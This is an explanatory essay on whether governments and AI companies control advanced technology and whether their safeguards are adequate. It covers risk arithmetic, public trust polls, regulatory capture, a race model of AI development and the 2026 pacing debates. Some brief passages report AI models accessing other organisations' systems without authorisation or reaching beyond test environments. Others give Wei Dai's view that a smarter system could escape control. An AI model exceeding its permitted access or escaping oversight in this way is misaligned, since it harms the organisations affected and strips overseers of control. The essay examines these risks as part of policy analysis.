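# Do Governments and Companies Control Advanced Technology, and Are Their Safeguards Adequate?

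## What the claim says and how to test it

Governments and large companies decide who may build, own and use most dangerous technologies, from nuclear weapons to laboratory viruses. Many people assume that the leaders of these institutions control these technologies, have built adequate safeguards, and will do the same with artificial intelligence (AI). Luke Muehlhauser's *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) asks whether we can trust the world's "elite decision-makers" to handle the arrival of human-level AI without the special efforts that writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary.

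Muehlhauser then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to make the creation of smarter-than-human AI go well. He asked because extra work on AI risk adds little if leaders will manage anyway. He sketched a hopeful argument that visible warning signs will prompt leaders to act in time, but objected that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning. In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI* (2013), he gave his own answer, "probably not," and called the question worth more investigation.

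### Control and safeguards

The claim says both that elites control a technology and that its safeguards are adequate, two statements that are easily confused. Control means the ability to decide who holds a technology, how it behaves and what people use it for, and to stop it when necessary. A safeguard is a technical, organisational or legal measure meant to prevent or limit harm.

Control and safeguards can exist without each other, as driving a car shows. A sober driver with good brakes on a dry road, but no seat belt, has full control and poor safeguards, and may die if a lorry pulls out. If the same driver wears a seat belt and hits black ice at walking pace in an empty car park, he has no control over the car, but the worst likely outcome is a dented bumper. A government's power to give orders about a technology therefore does not show that the public is safe from it, nor does a harmless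 accident show that anyone was in charge.

Control can also fail in one respect and hold in the others. Controlling who has a technology depends on locks, borders and secrecy. Controlling how it behaves is a separate problem, and a pressing one for AI, because an AI system may act in ways its makers did not intend. Controlling what people use it for is separate again, since a system that follows every instruction will also follow a criminal's. *Will AI harm humans?* reports a CBS News poll of 2,051 US adults from September 2026. Most said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use models to harm others. A remedy for one of these worries may do nothing for the other. For example, better training might make a model do what its owner wants without stopping the owner from using it to harm people.

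The power to stop a technology matters most when other safeguards have failed. Using it is difficult because someone has to notice the problem, have the authority to stop the technology, and accept the consequences of stopping it.

Control over use is hardest with a dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. Governments can ban nerve gas outright because few people would want to keep it. But most respondents to the CBS News poll thought that the United States needs AI to compete and that AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Leaders who want to keep the benefits have to distinguish good uses from bad ones case by case.

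### When safeguards are adequate

Safeguards are adequate if they keep the total chance of a harm, over the whole period in which it could happen, acceptably low for the size of the harm. This standard is stricter for larger harms and harder to meet over longer periods.

Size is the more intuitive of the two. A railway can run 1% of its trains late and still offer excellent service, but nobody would fly with an airline if 1% of its flights crashed. A 1% chance of an event that kills 100 million people amounts, on average, to a million deaths. Jonah Sinick, a researcher whom Muehlhauser asked to study how policy-makers had handled earlier dangers, applied this reasoning to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), he concluded that even if the crisis had only about a 1% chance of leading to all-out nuclear war, the way the leaders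 handled it was evidence against elites handling AI well. MIRI labelled this a guess from a shallow investigation. Whether or not he was right about the crisis, a low probability is a poor defence when the possible harm is large enough.

Time is where intuition goes wrong. Suppose that the safeguards on some technology leave a 1% chance of disaster each year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99. If the chance stays the same and one year's luck has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through 50 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or 0.99^50, which is about 0.605. The chance of at least one disaster is what remains:

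1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395, or about 39.5%.

In general, a yearly chance p gives a total of 1 − (1 − p)^n over n years.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Because yearly risks accumulate, a safeguard that seems adequate for a single year can be far too weak over a lifetime. Keeping the fifty-year total to 1% requires a yearly chance of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

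The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, which is seldom true. Safeguards can improve, and a year of crisis is more dangerous than a quiet one. Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the result. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2% has an average estimate of 1%, but should put the fifty-year chance of disaster at about 32%, which is still high but lower than 39.5%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero.

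The same arithmetic shows how much a clean record should count as evidence of good safeguards. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is either 1% or 0.02%, and that both are equally likely at the start. The chance of fifty years without a disaster is 60.5% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. After fifty such years, the probability of the lower risk rises from 50% to only about 62%. A clean record that long is therefore weak evidence of good safeguards, and people who cite it as proof are claiming too much.

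Researchers study near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not, because they can be far more common than disasters and so offer more to learn from. But near misses are hard to interpret. Each one is a sign that something went wrong and that something stopped it, which may have been a safeguard or luck. To tell which, researchers need to know what prevented the disaster and whether it would do so again.

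Past cases also have to resemble AI to be useful evidence about it. Muehlhauser and Sinick listed six features to look for: a threat that arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, very little earlier experience of it, a need for difficult global coordination, a need for careful work in advance, strong personal incentives for policy-makers to solve the problem, and global consequences, whether good or bad. Smallpox was eradicated through successful coordination, but it fits poorly because the disease arrived millennia before the campaign against it. MIRI examined a handful of cases and could not draw a confident conclusion.

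### Who counts as elites

Elites are the people whose decisions direct governments, large companies and leading scientific institutions. They include heads of government, senior officials, chief executives, board members and the heads of major laboratories. The term excludes most engineers and voters, who may influence these decisions but don't make them.

The word misleadingly suggests a single group with a single will. In October 2026, even leaders of the companies developing the most capable AI models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). President Donald Trump pushed back because he feared China would gain an advantage. All of them are elites by any definition, yet they disagreed about what to do with AI. A poll question about whether "they" have AI under control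 doesn't account for that disagreement.

When responsibility is divided, people can fail to prevent a disaster even if they share an interest in avoiding it. Sinick's example was the financial crisis of 2008, which he studied through a book by the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The causes Blinder lists include heavy borrowing, bad mortgage lending, lax regulation, poor work by credit-rating agencies and pay schemes that rewarded recklessness, and no one group was behind all of them. Sinick found that some risks went unaddressed because no existing agency was responsible for them. Some key figures collected large bonuses, but a recession is bad for most businesses, and Sinick thought that this one had left many powerful people worse off. They still failed to recognise the danger and coordinate against it.

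He drew only a small lesson for AI from this, and one book is weak evidence for a larger one. But the case shows how a word like "control" can mislead, since a bank could control its own lending while nobody controlled the total.

### Four answers

Opinions on whether elites control dangerous technology fall roughly into four camps. Some people say institutions are in control. In *Elites and AI*, for example, Sinick expected elites to handle AI about as well as human limits allow. Others say institutions are in control but serve themselves. Large majorities in a May 2026 CBS News poll suspected this of AI companies, saying that more power for the companies was a top motive for promoting AI. Some say nobody is in control, including the cryptographer Wei Dai, who thought leaders might scramble to slow AI down at the last minute and would probably be too late. Others say institutions restrict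 too much, holding back technologies that would do more good than harm.

These people disagree about different things. Those who think that elites serve themselves accept that elites have control but doubt that the safeguards protect anyone else. Those who complain of too many restrictions may accept both the control and the safeguards, but object to the burden the restrictions impose. Only those who say that nobody is in control dispute that governments and companies control the technology.

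### What trust can tell us

At least in the United States, only a minority of people believe that institutions have AI under control. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024. Among the public, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Experts were far more enthusiastic about AI in general, but 53% of them lacked confidence in the government and 55% lacked confidence in the companies.

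The expert figures represent only the people who replied, because the researchers recruited authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences and did not weight the answers. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. Company staff see more of what goes on inside the companies, but they also have more reason to think well of it. The survey cannot separate these two effects, so neither figure settles how responsible the companies are.

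Later polling gives a stronger reason not to treat trust as a measure of control. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the questions again in February 2026 and found that distrust of the government on AI had risen slightly, to 67%. But distrust fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The government cannot have become both better and worse at regulating AI. The most likely explanation is that many people were rating the party in power, since the White House had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025.

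Trust in official information moved the same way. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%.

Trust can also be low where the evidence of safety is good. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* reports that by 2020 only 27% of Americans thought genetically modified foods were safe, while about 88% of scientists in a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought they were. Trust can be too high, too, as it was among investors who relied on credit ratings before 2008. Most people have no way to inspect a reactor, a vaccine trial or an AI model, so they judge the institutions behind it, often on grounds other than evidence of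 safety.

Public opinion affects how governments use their control over technology. IPS Journal reports that after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, widespread opposition led the German government to shut down all of its nuclear power plants, although the accident had not changed how those plants worked.

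## The case that institutions are in control

Muehlhauser (2013) set out the most careful case for trusting leaders with AI, but he did so for the sake of argument and said that he did not endorse it. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, and warned that Shulman did not necessarily accept the details. Later that year Shulman co-wrote a paper on the opposite worry. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which each team has an incentive to skimp on safety to finish first.

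The hopeful argument has three steps:

1. Visible signals will probably precede human-level AI.
2. Leaders who see such signals will probably take safety measures.
3. Those measures will probably be enough.

### The reasons for each step

There should be signs that human-level AI is approaching, because AI tends to improve gradually. New ideas often need years of tinkering before they work well, and when Muehlhauser wrote, performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly improved smoothly. News that a machine has matched people at some task influences opinion, and should become more common as human-level AI gets closer. Researchers could also track how well AI systems improve other AI systems, the ability behind many fears of a sudden leap.

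Leaders will probably respond to signals because they have responded to other dangers and because information becomes easier to get over time. Muehlhauser cited two such responses, the effective measures against asteroids and the large resources that go into limiting climate change. The asteroid example gives limited support because no industry loses money when astronomers search for asteroids. Action on climate change does cost industries money, and in the same essay Muehlhauser listed climate change among the issues that elites had failed to handle wisely.

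The measures should be enough partly because leaders don't have to understand AI themselves. They can find good advice with simple rules, such as listening to Nobel laureates. The easiest AI systems to build may also be ones whose makers can adjust how readily they act, and early systems could help solve the safety problems of later ones. It might also be possible to overcome arms races. These are only possibilities, and this step of the argument has the least evidence behind it.

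### Self-interest

People in power would suffer from an AI catastrophe along with everybody else. *Elites and AI* quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, who argued that somebody would have profited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and taken over the world, but nobody would profit if AI got out of control and killed everyone. Sinick likewise thought that even people who don't care about the far future would want to prevent such a disaster.

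Climate change gives leaders much less of a selfish reason to act. MIRI noted that it should mostly harm disadvantaged people in poor countries rather than policy-makers, so a weak response to it does not show that leaders would neglect a danger to themselves. Sinick also cited nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, as a sign that people are better at averting bad outcomes than he would have guessed.

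The economist James Miller thought that the threat of total destruction could make private investors bolder. He imagined betting on a racehorse when the world will end if she loses. Suppose she has a 10% chance of winning and pays five times the stake. Normally that is a bad bet, because it returns half the stake on average. But if the world ends when she loses, money kept in the bank becomes worthless too. The bettor therefore only needs to consider what happens if she wins, in which case the money bet is worth five times as much as it would have been in the bank.

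Miller's reasoning works for an investor whose money makes no difference to the race, but not for a president or chief executive whose decision changes the chance that the world ends. Such leaders can improve their own odds of survival by being careful. Self-interest should therefore restrain leaders most when few people make the decisions and each knows that their own choice affects the outcome.

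It also restrains only those who believe in the danger. Sinick suspected that people who think a risk is small will agree that someone should deal with it but assume someone else will. He noted that before the 2008 financial crisis, Lawrence Summers and other powerful figures ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing.

### Learning from small failures

Leaders may not need much foresight if AI causes small problems before large ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose scenario appears in *Elites and AI*, expected people to face a slightly easier version of each control problem first, with slightly lower stakes. He also expected economic incentives to shift effort between control and capability as needed. AI systems that are hard to control are less useful, which increases the reward for fixing them. When control is good, developers can return to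 making the systems more capable. Christiano did not think this was guaranteed, and the same document covers what could go wrong.

Other researchers have been optimistic for similar reasons. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) described conversations with five researchers, including Christiano, who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI and all seemed to expect progress without sudden jumps. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued that AI systems would probably have less serious failures before any that caused extinction, and that researchers would learn from the early ones. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* reports that he saw a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention.

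A 90% chance that AI systems will be safe is a high estimate for someone in the field, but it leaves a 10% chance that they will not be. If human extinction makes up even a small part of that 10%, the risk is much too large to call the safeguards adequate.

Part of this optimism has nothing to do with institutions. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention*, his newsletter summary of four of the interviews, Shah noted that the optimists were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments that AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks the problem is easy can expect a good outcome without having much faith in the people who have to solve it.

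The optimists' argument depends on researchers fixing the causes of failures. Bergal had the impression that researchers at MIRI expected incentives to push people to patch over a problem and put the system back into use. She thought economists or sociologists might be better placed than safety researchers to settle the matter. Shah and Christiano both said evidence of how institutions handle comparable problems could change their minds.

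Adam Gleave, another of the optimists, worried that AI researchers cared more about flashy results than about reliable systems. He thought they would not focus on reliability until they came under strong outside or commercial pressure. He said self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, but that their risks were very obvious.

People may also learn the wrong lesson from small failures. Wei Dai thought that even with steady progress and apparent success in controlling AI, some system would probably become intelligent enough to escape control. Reward and punishment, trade and the law may all work on systems no smarter than people but fail on smarter ones. If so, years of success with weaker systems would make leaders more confident but no safer.

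### Company heads and officials in 2026

Some of the most powerful people in AI now make parts of this case in public. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier" of AI development. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that he argued individual companies have the responsibility and the incentives to slow down when safety requires it. In his view, users will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions, and companies face liability if their systems cause harm. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, took him to mean that these pressures are the best safeguards available. A company could also lose skilled staff after an accident, because they can find work elsewhere.

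Zuckerberg offered Meta as an example, saying it had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking competitors to wait as well. He also supported using independent evaluators. The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes put caution ahead of speed, but it is a single case, described by the company's own head, and it does not show how safe the model was at release.

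Customers are also an incomplete safeguard. They want an agent that does what they ask, but criminals want that too. Many of the people AI might harm are not customers. Liability gives those people some protection, but only up to the amount the company can pay, and no court can compensate the victims of a disaster that kills most of them. These incentives should work best against frequent, modest harms that victims can trace to a product, as in Gleave's example of cars, and worst against the largest harms.

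Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has gone further, saying that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

President Trump also prefers self-regulation. On 29 September he and six executives signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. He told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes a post in which Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended. Amodei signed too, but he spoke of "very real risks" and said that how to address them was still under discussion.

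### Adequate now, or adequate in time

These statements combine two claims. The first is that today's safeguards are adequate for today's AI models. The second is that adequate safeguards will exist by the time more dangerous models do. Trump was describing the present as he saw it. Much of the accord consists of promises, which can justify confidence only as companies carry them out.

Shulman's argument is entirely about the future. Someone who accepts it can admit that current safeguards have holes, and may even see small accidents as useful warnings. But adequate safeguards then have to be in place before the danger arrives. A company that learns from its mistakes and builds excellent controls has still failed if it builds them two years after it needed them.

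The claim that leaders will do their best is weaker than either of these. Sinick said that most of his reasons for optimism were reasons to expect a nearly ideal response, not necessarily a low risk. People might correctly recognise that building a certain AI would have a 99% chance of causing extinction, and adopt policies against building it. Those policies could still fail at some point in the next 10,000 years.

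### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser doubted the hopeful argument partly because elites tend to ignore warnings. He also saw a greater than 10% chance that no visible signals would precede AI, and he thought the safety measures elites took would probably be insufficient.

His doubts add up quickly because all three steps have to hold. Suppose there is a 90% chance of visible signals, slightly more than Muehlhauser allowed. Suppose also that leaders who see the signals have an 80% chance of acting, and that their measures then have a 70% chance of being enough. The chance that the whole argument holds is

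0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50, or about 50%.

The 80% and 70% are only illustrations. The other 50% is not the chance of disaster, because AI could turn out to be easy to control even if leaders do little.

Events since 2013 have supported the prediction that signals would come. Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) lists some early reactions to them, including an executive order on AI safety from President Biden, a British safety summit, a congressional hearing and a public warning from leading AI scientists about extinction. These came while AI was still relatively harmless. More serious signals followed. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to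 Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

In the example above, being certain that warning signals will appear raises the chance that the argument holds only from 50% to 56%. Most of the doubt is about what leaders do after a warning.

People can see the same warning sign and disagree about what it means. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI. A fire alarm lets everyone leave a building without looking foolish, because they all know that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that no event would create the same common knowledge that it was time to act on AI. The events of September 2026 partly support him. Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed incidents by the end of the month, yet Amodei wanted the industry to slow down together and Zuckerberg saw no need to.

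Barnett expected governments to tighten regulation as AI grew more capable and public fear increased. He gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. Progress since then has been uneven, with President Trump revoking Biden's order in January 2025.

Barnett did not claim that the rules would necessarily work. He worried more about bad rules than about neglect, and his example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong bipartisan support. The act made it illegal to break digital locks even when the copying itself infringed no copyright. Some critics argue that it discouraged cryptography research worldwide and made computer systems less secure, while doing little to stop piracy.

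## The case that rules are captured and competition defeats caution

Leaders may fail to act even on a clear warning. Some critics expect this because companies and officials control dangerous technology and run it for their own benefit. Others expect it because nobody has control, since any company or country that slows down loses to one that doesn't. The public can try to replace self-interested rule-makers, but if competition is the problem, the replacements will face the same rivals and do much the same thing.

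### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Most readers now associate the idea of capture with Stigler, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

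Stigler started from the state's power to compel. Only a government can tax people, ban a product or jail someone for working without a licence, and an industry can profit from that power. It can ask for subsidies, fixed prices or measures that hold back substitutes. Above all, it can ask the government to keep new competitors out, which is often worth more than a subsidy because subsidies attract newcomers who want a share. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

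A rule that protects an industry from competition may look like a safeguard. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks. The public had good reason to worry about damage to the roads, but railways also wanted to hold back a new competitor. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains, even though a heavy truck damages the road equally in both cases.

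Voters put up with such rules partly because of what the economist Mancur Olson called the logic of collective action. When a large group shares a benefit, each member gets it whether or not they helped win it, so most leave the work to others. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains that Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers overcome this problem more easily than scattered consumers do.

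Firms can gain far more from lobbying than individual citizens can. Suppose a rule would cost five firms $200 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. The firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $2 billion, so the rule is worth having. Now suppose a $50 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 30 percentage points. Each firm would save $60 million on average (30% of $200 million), so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. With an equally effective campaign for the rule, each citizen would gain only $6 on average, so no citizen would profit from paying for it.

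Most citizens would not find out about the rule, because the time it would take to read it is worth more to them than $20. Politicians know this. Stigler argued that parties need votes and resources, and that an industry can supply both. If a legislator refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone else, while the people the legislator protected may never notice.

The pressure continues after a rule takes effect. A regulator has to understand how a reactor or an AI model works, and the firm that built it usually knows the most about it. Officials with this expertise may also hope to work in the industry later, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Stigler suspected that legislators received much of their reward outside politics, and he thought this might explain why so many of them were lawyers, since a company can send business to a politician's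 law firm without paying a bribe. An official who hears mostly from the industry may also sincerely come to agree with it.

Capture can also produce rules that are expensive to follow. Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, describes how Sam Peltzman, who defended a less absolute version of Stigler's theory, applied this point to drug safety. US regulators require companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small ones. A big company may therefore welcome a costly safety rule because it hurts competitors more.

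The theory gives more reason to expect executives and officials to ignore harms to scattered outsiders than to ignore a disaster that would kill them too, provided they believe the danger is real.

### A race in which caution loses

Competition can defeat caution even when nobody is corrupt and everyone understands the danger. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how.

In the model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other's victories. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers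 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. The two options are equally good when

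s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses safety Δ/e, because the follower would gain by overtaking if the leader were any safer. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader chooses complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level of about 0.3. That is worth more to the follower than the 0.25 it would get from staying behind.

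Racing leaves both teams worse off. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. Instead, they get 0.4 and 0.2. A closer race is more dangerous. With a lead of 0.05, the chance of disaster is 90%, and when the teams are level they take no precautions. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can take full precautions without being overtaken, which is one reason a careful developer might want to stay well ahead.

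Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when each team's capability is random. The table shows what their formulas give when e = 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
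| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that doesn't know must consider that it might win without cutting corners, in which case cutting them would only spoil its victory. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, can see when precautions would make it lose. At this level of hostility between teams, knowing every team's capability is less dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be more dangerous when the teams dislike each other more.

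Adding teams to the race always increases the danger if teams know nobody's capability, including their own, or if they know everybody's. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger when capability affects who wins much more than precautions do. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. The model assumes that skimping on safety always helps a team win, so it cannot test whether that is true of AI. Zuckerberg's argument that customers want reliable agents implies that it often isn't. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, which rules out the learning from small failures that Christiano expected. Finally, it assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If such a team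 caused one only one time in ten, the total chance of disaster could never exceed 10%.

The model has no regulators, courts or treaties either. But the teams in it all know exactly how dangerous their AI is, which is an optimistic assumption. Real developers who underestimate the danger would have even less reason to hold back.

### Why lawsuits may not make firms careful

Liability could change these incentives, but only up to the amount a firm can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied people and firms that are "judgment proof" because they owe more in damages than they own.

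Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the firm can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is only 1% of that, or $1 billion. If it spent $5 billion to remove the danger, on average society would be $95 billion better off and the firm $4 billion worse off.

A richer firm has more to lose, but still less than the harm it could cause. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at almost $1 trillion. In the example, a firm of that size would expect to pay at most $10 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. Even that estimate is too high, because the firm's shares would lose much of their value after such a disaster.

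Shavell (2005) later examined two remedies: requiring people to own enough assets, or to buy liability insurance, before they do something dangerous. Someone whose assets cover any harm they might cause has the right incentive to take care and to avoid activities that aren't worth the risk. These remedies suit harms that firms and insurers can cover. Nobody can insure $10 trillion, so requiring full coverage for a risk that large would amount to a ban.

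### The charge of capture in AI

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by asking whether the industry should police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that an unrestrained race for market share was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. His objection concerns how much power Amodei has, so it holds even if Amodei is sincere.

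The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuses AI companies of presenting regulation as a barrier to innovation. It criticises Anthropic for wavering over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Anthropic first opposed the bill, but in August 2024 Amodei wrote to the state's governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs," adding that the company was not certain.

Others accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a July 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, said that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition." According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back, partly through "regulatory monopolies." Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had faced accusations of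 regulatory capture for supporting AI rules.

Stigler's theory can explain both complaints, since a firm can profit from blocking a rule or from winning one that hurts its rivals. But if opposing a rule and supporting it both count as signs of capture, nothing a company does can be evidence against capture. A more useful test is whom the rule would burden. A rule that falls hardest on the leading companies is hard to explain as capture, while one that only large companies can afford to follow should raise suspicion.

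Amodei's plan is mixed evidence that companies capture the rules. Outside evaluators would watch Anthropic, and the plan's requirements apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, so most start-ups would not have to meet them. But a limit on the pace of progress could protect whichever company was ahead when the limit began.

### Developers who say they cannot slow down alone

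In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement with 1,171 signatures in the version on its website. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." His colleague Shantanu Jain thought that companies and countries each had an interest in going as fast as possible even if humanity did not, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

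The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its signatories disagreed about how useful those tools would be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, says that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

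Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made a similar argument a month earlier. It concedes that one company could pause immediately, but says this would mainly "change who the front-runner is." Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if it could verify that other leading developers had done the same.

In September, Amodei divided his proposals by who would have to agree to them. Anthropic could let independent evaluators work inside the company on its own, and he committed it to doing so. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress would require cooperation from other companies in democratic countries, and probably help from governments. A worldwide slowdown would also require an understanding with authoritarian states.

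OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins," Alberto reports. A government that thinks this way is competing in the AI race itself and is poorly suited to regulate it.

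The testimony of these executives and researchers is valuable because they know the pressure first-hand. It is also convenient for companies, because being unable to slow down alone gives them an excuse not to. Meta's delay of its Muse model suggests that companies have at least some freedom to be careful.

Good intentions may add to the pressure. Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to 2026 and led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere. But people who believe their company is safer than its rivals have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and this makes compromises on safety easier to justify. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do research to make AI more capable. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and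 finally came to see advancing the frontier as desirable.

That is one former employee's view. Amodei defends the company's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to do what it thought right. He admits to a "real tension," because a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field.

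Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company cuts corners for profit or to keep a less careful rival from winning. If its rivals verifiably slowed down, a company that had cut corners only because of competition would probably slow down too, as Anthropic expects it would, while one that mainly wants profit would probably look for reasons to carry on.

### Industries also lose

One ProMarket essay ranks overstatement first among five weaknesses in Stigler's article. In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), the legal scholar Richard Epstein argues that interest-group politics still thrives but that industry often loses. How often regulators serve the industries they oversee has to be measured, but there are good theoretical reasons to expect industries to lose some of the time.

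Stigler himself accepted that certain rules plainly hurt the industry they cover, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, though he considered them exceptions. He also noted that even an industry that gets the rules it wants has to put up with slow procedures and make room for powerful outsiders. Its largest companies do not always benefit most. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

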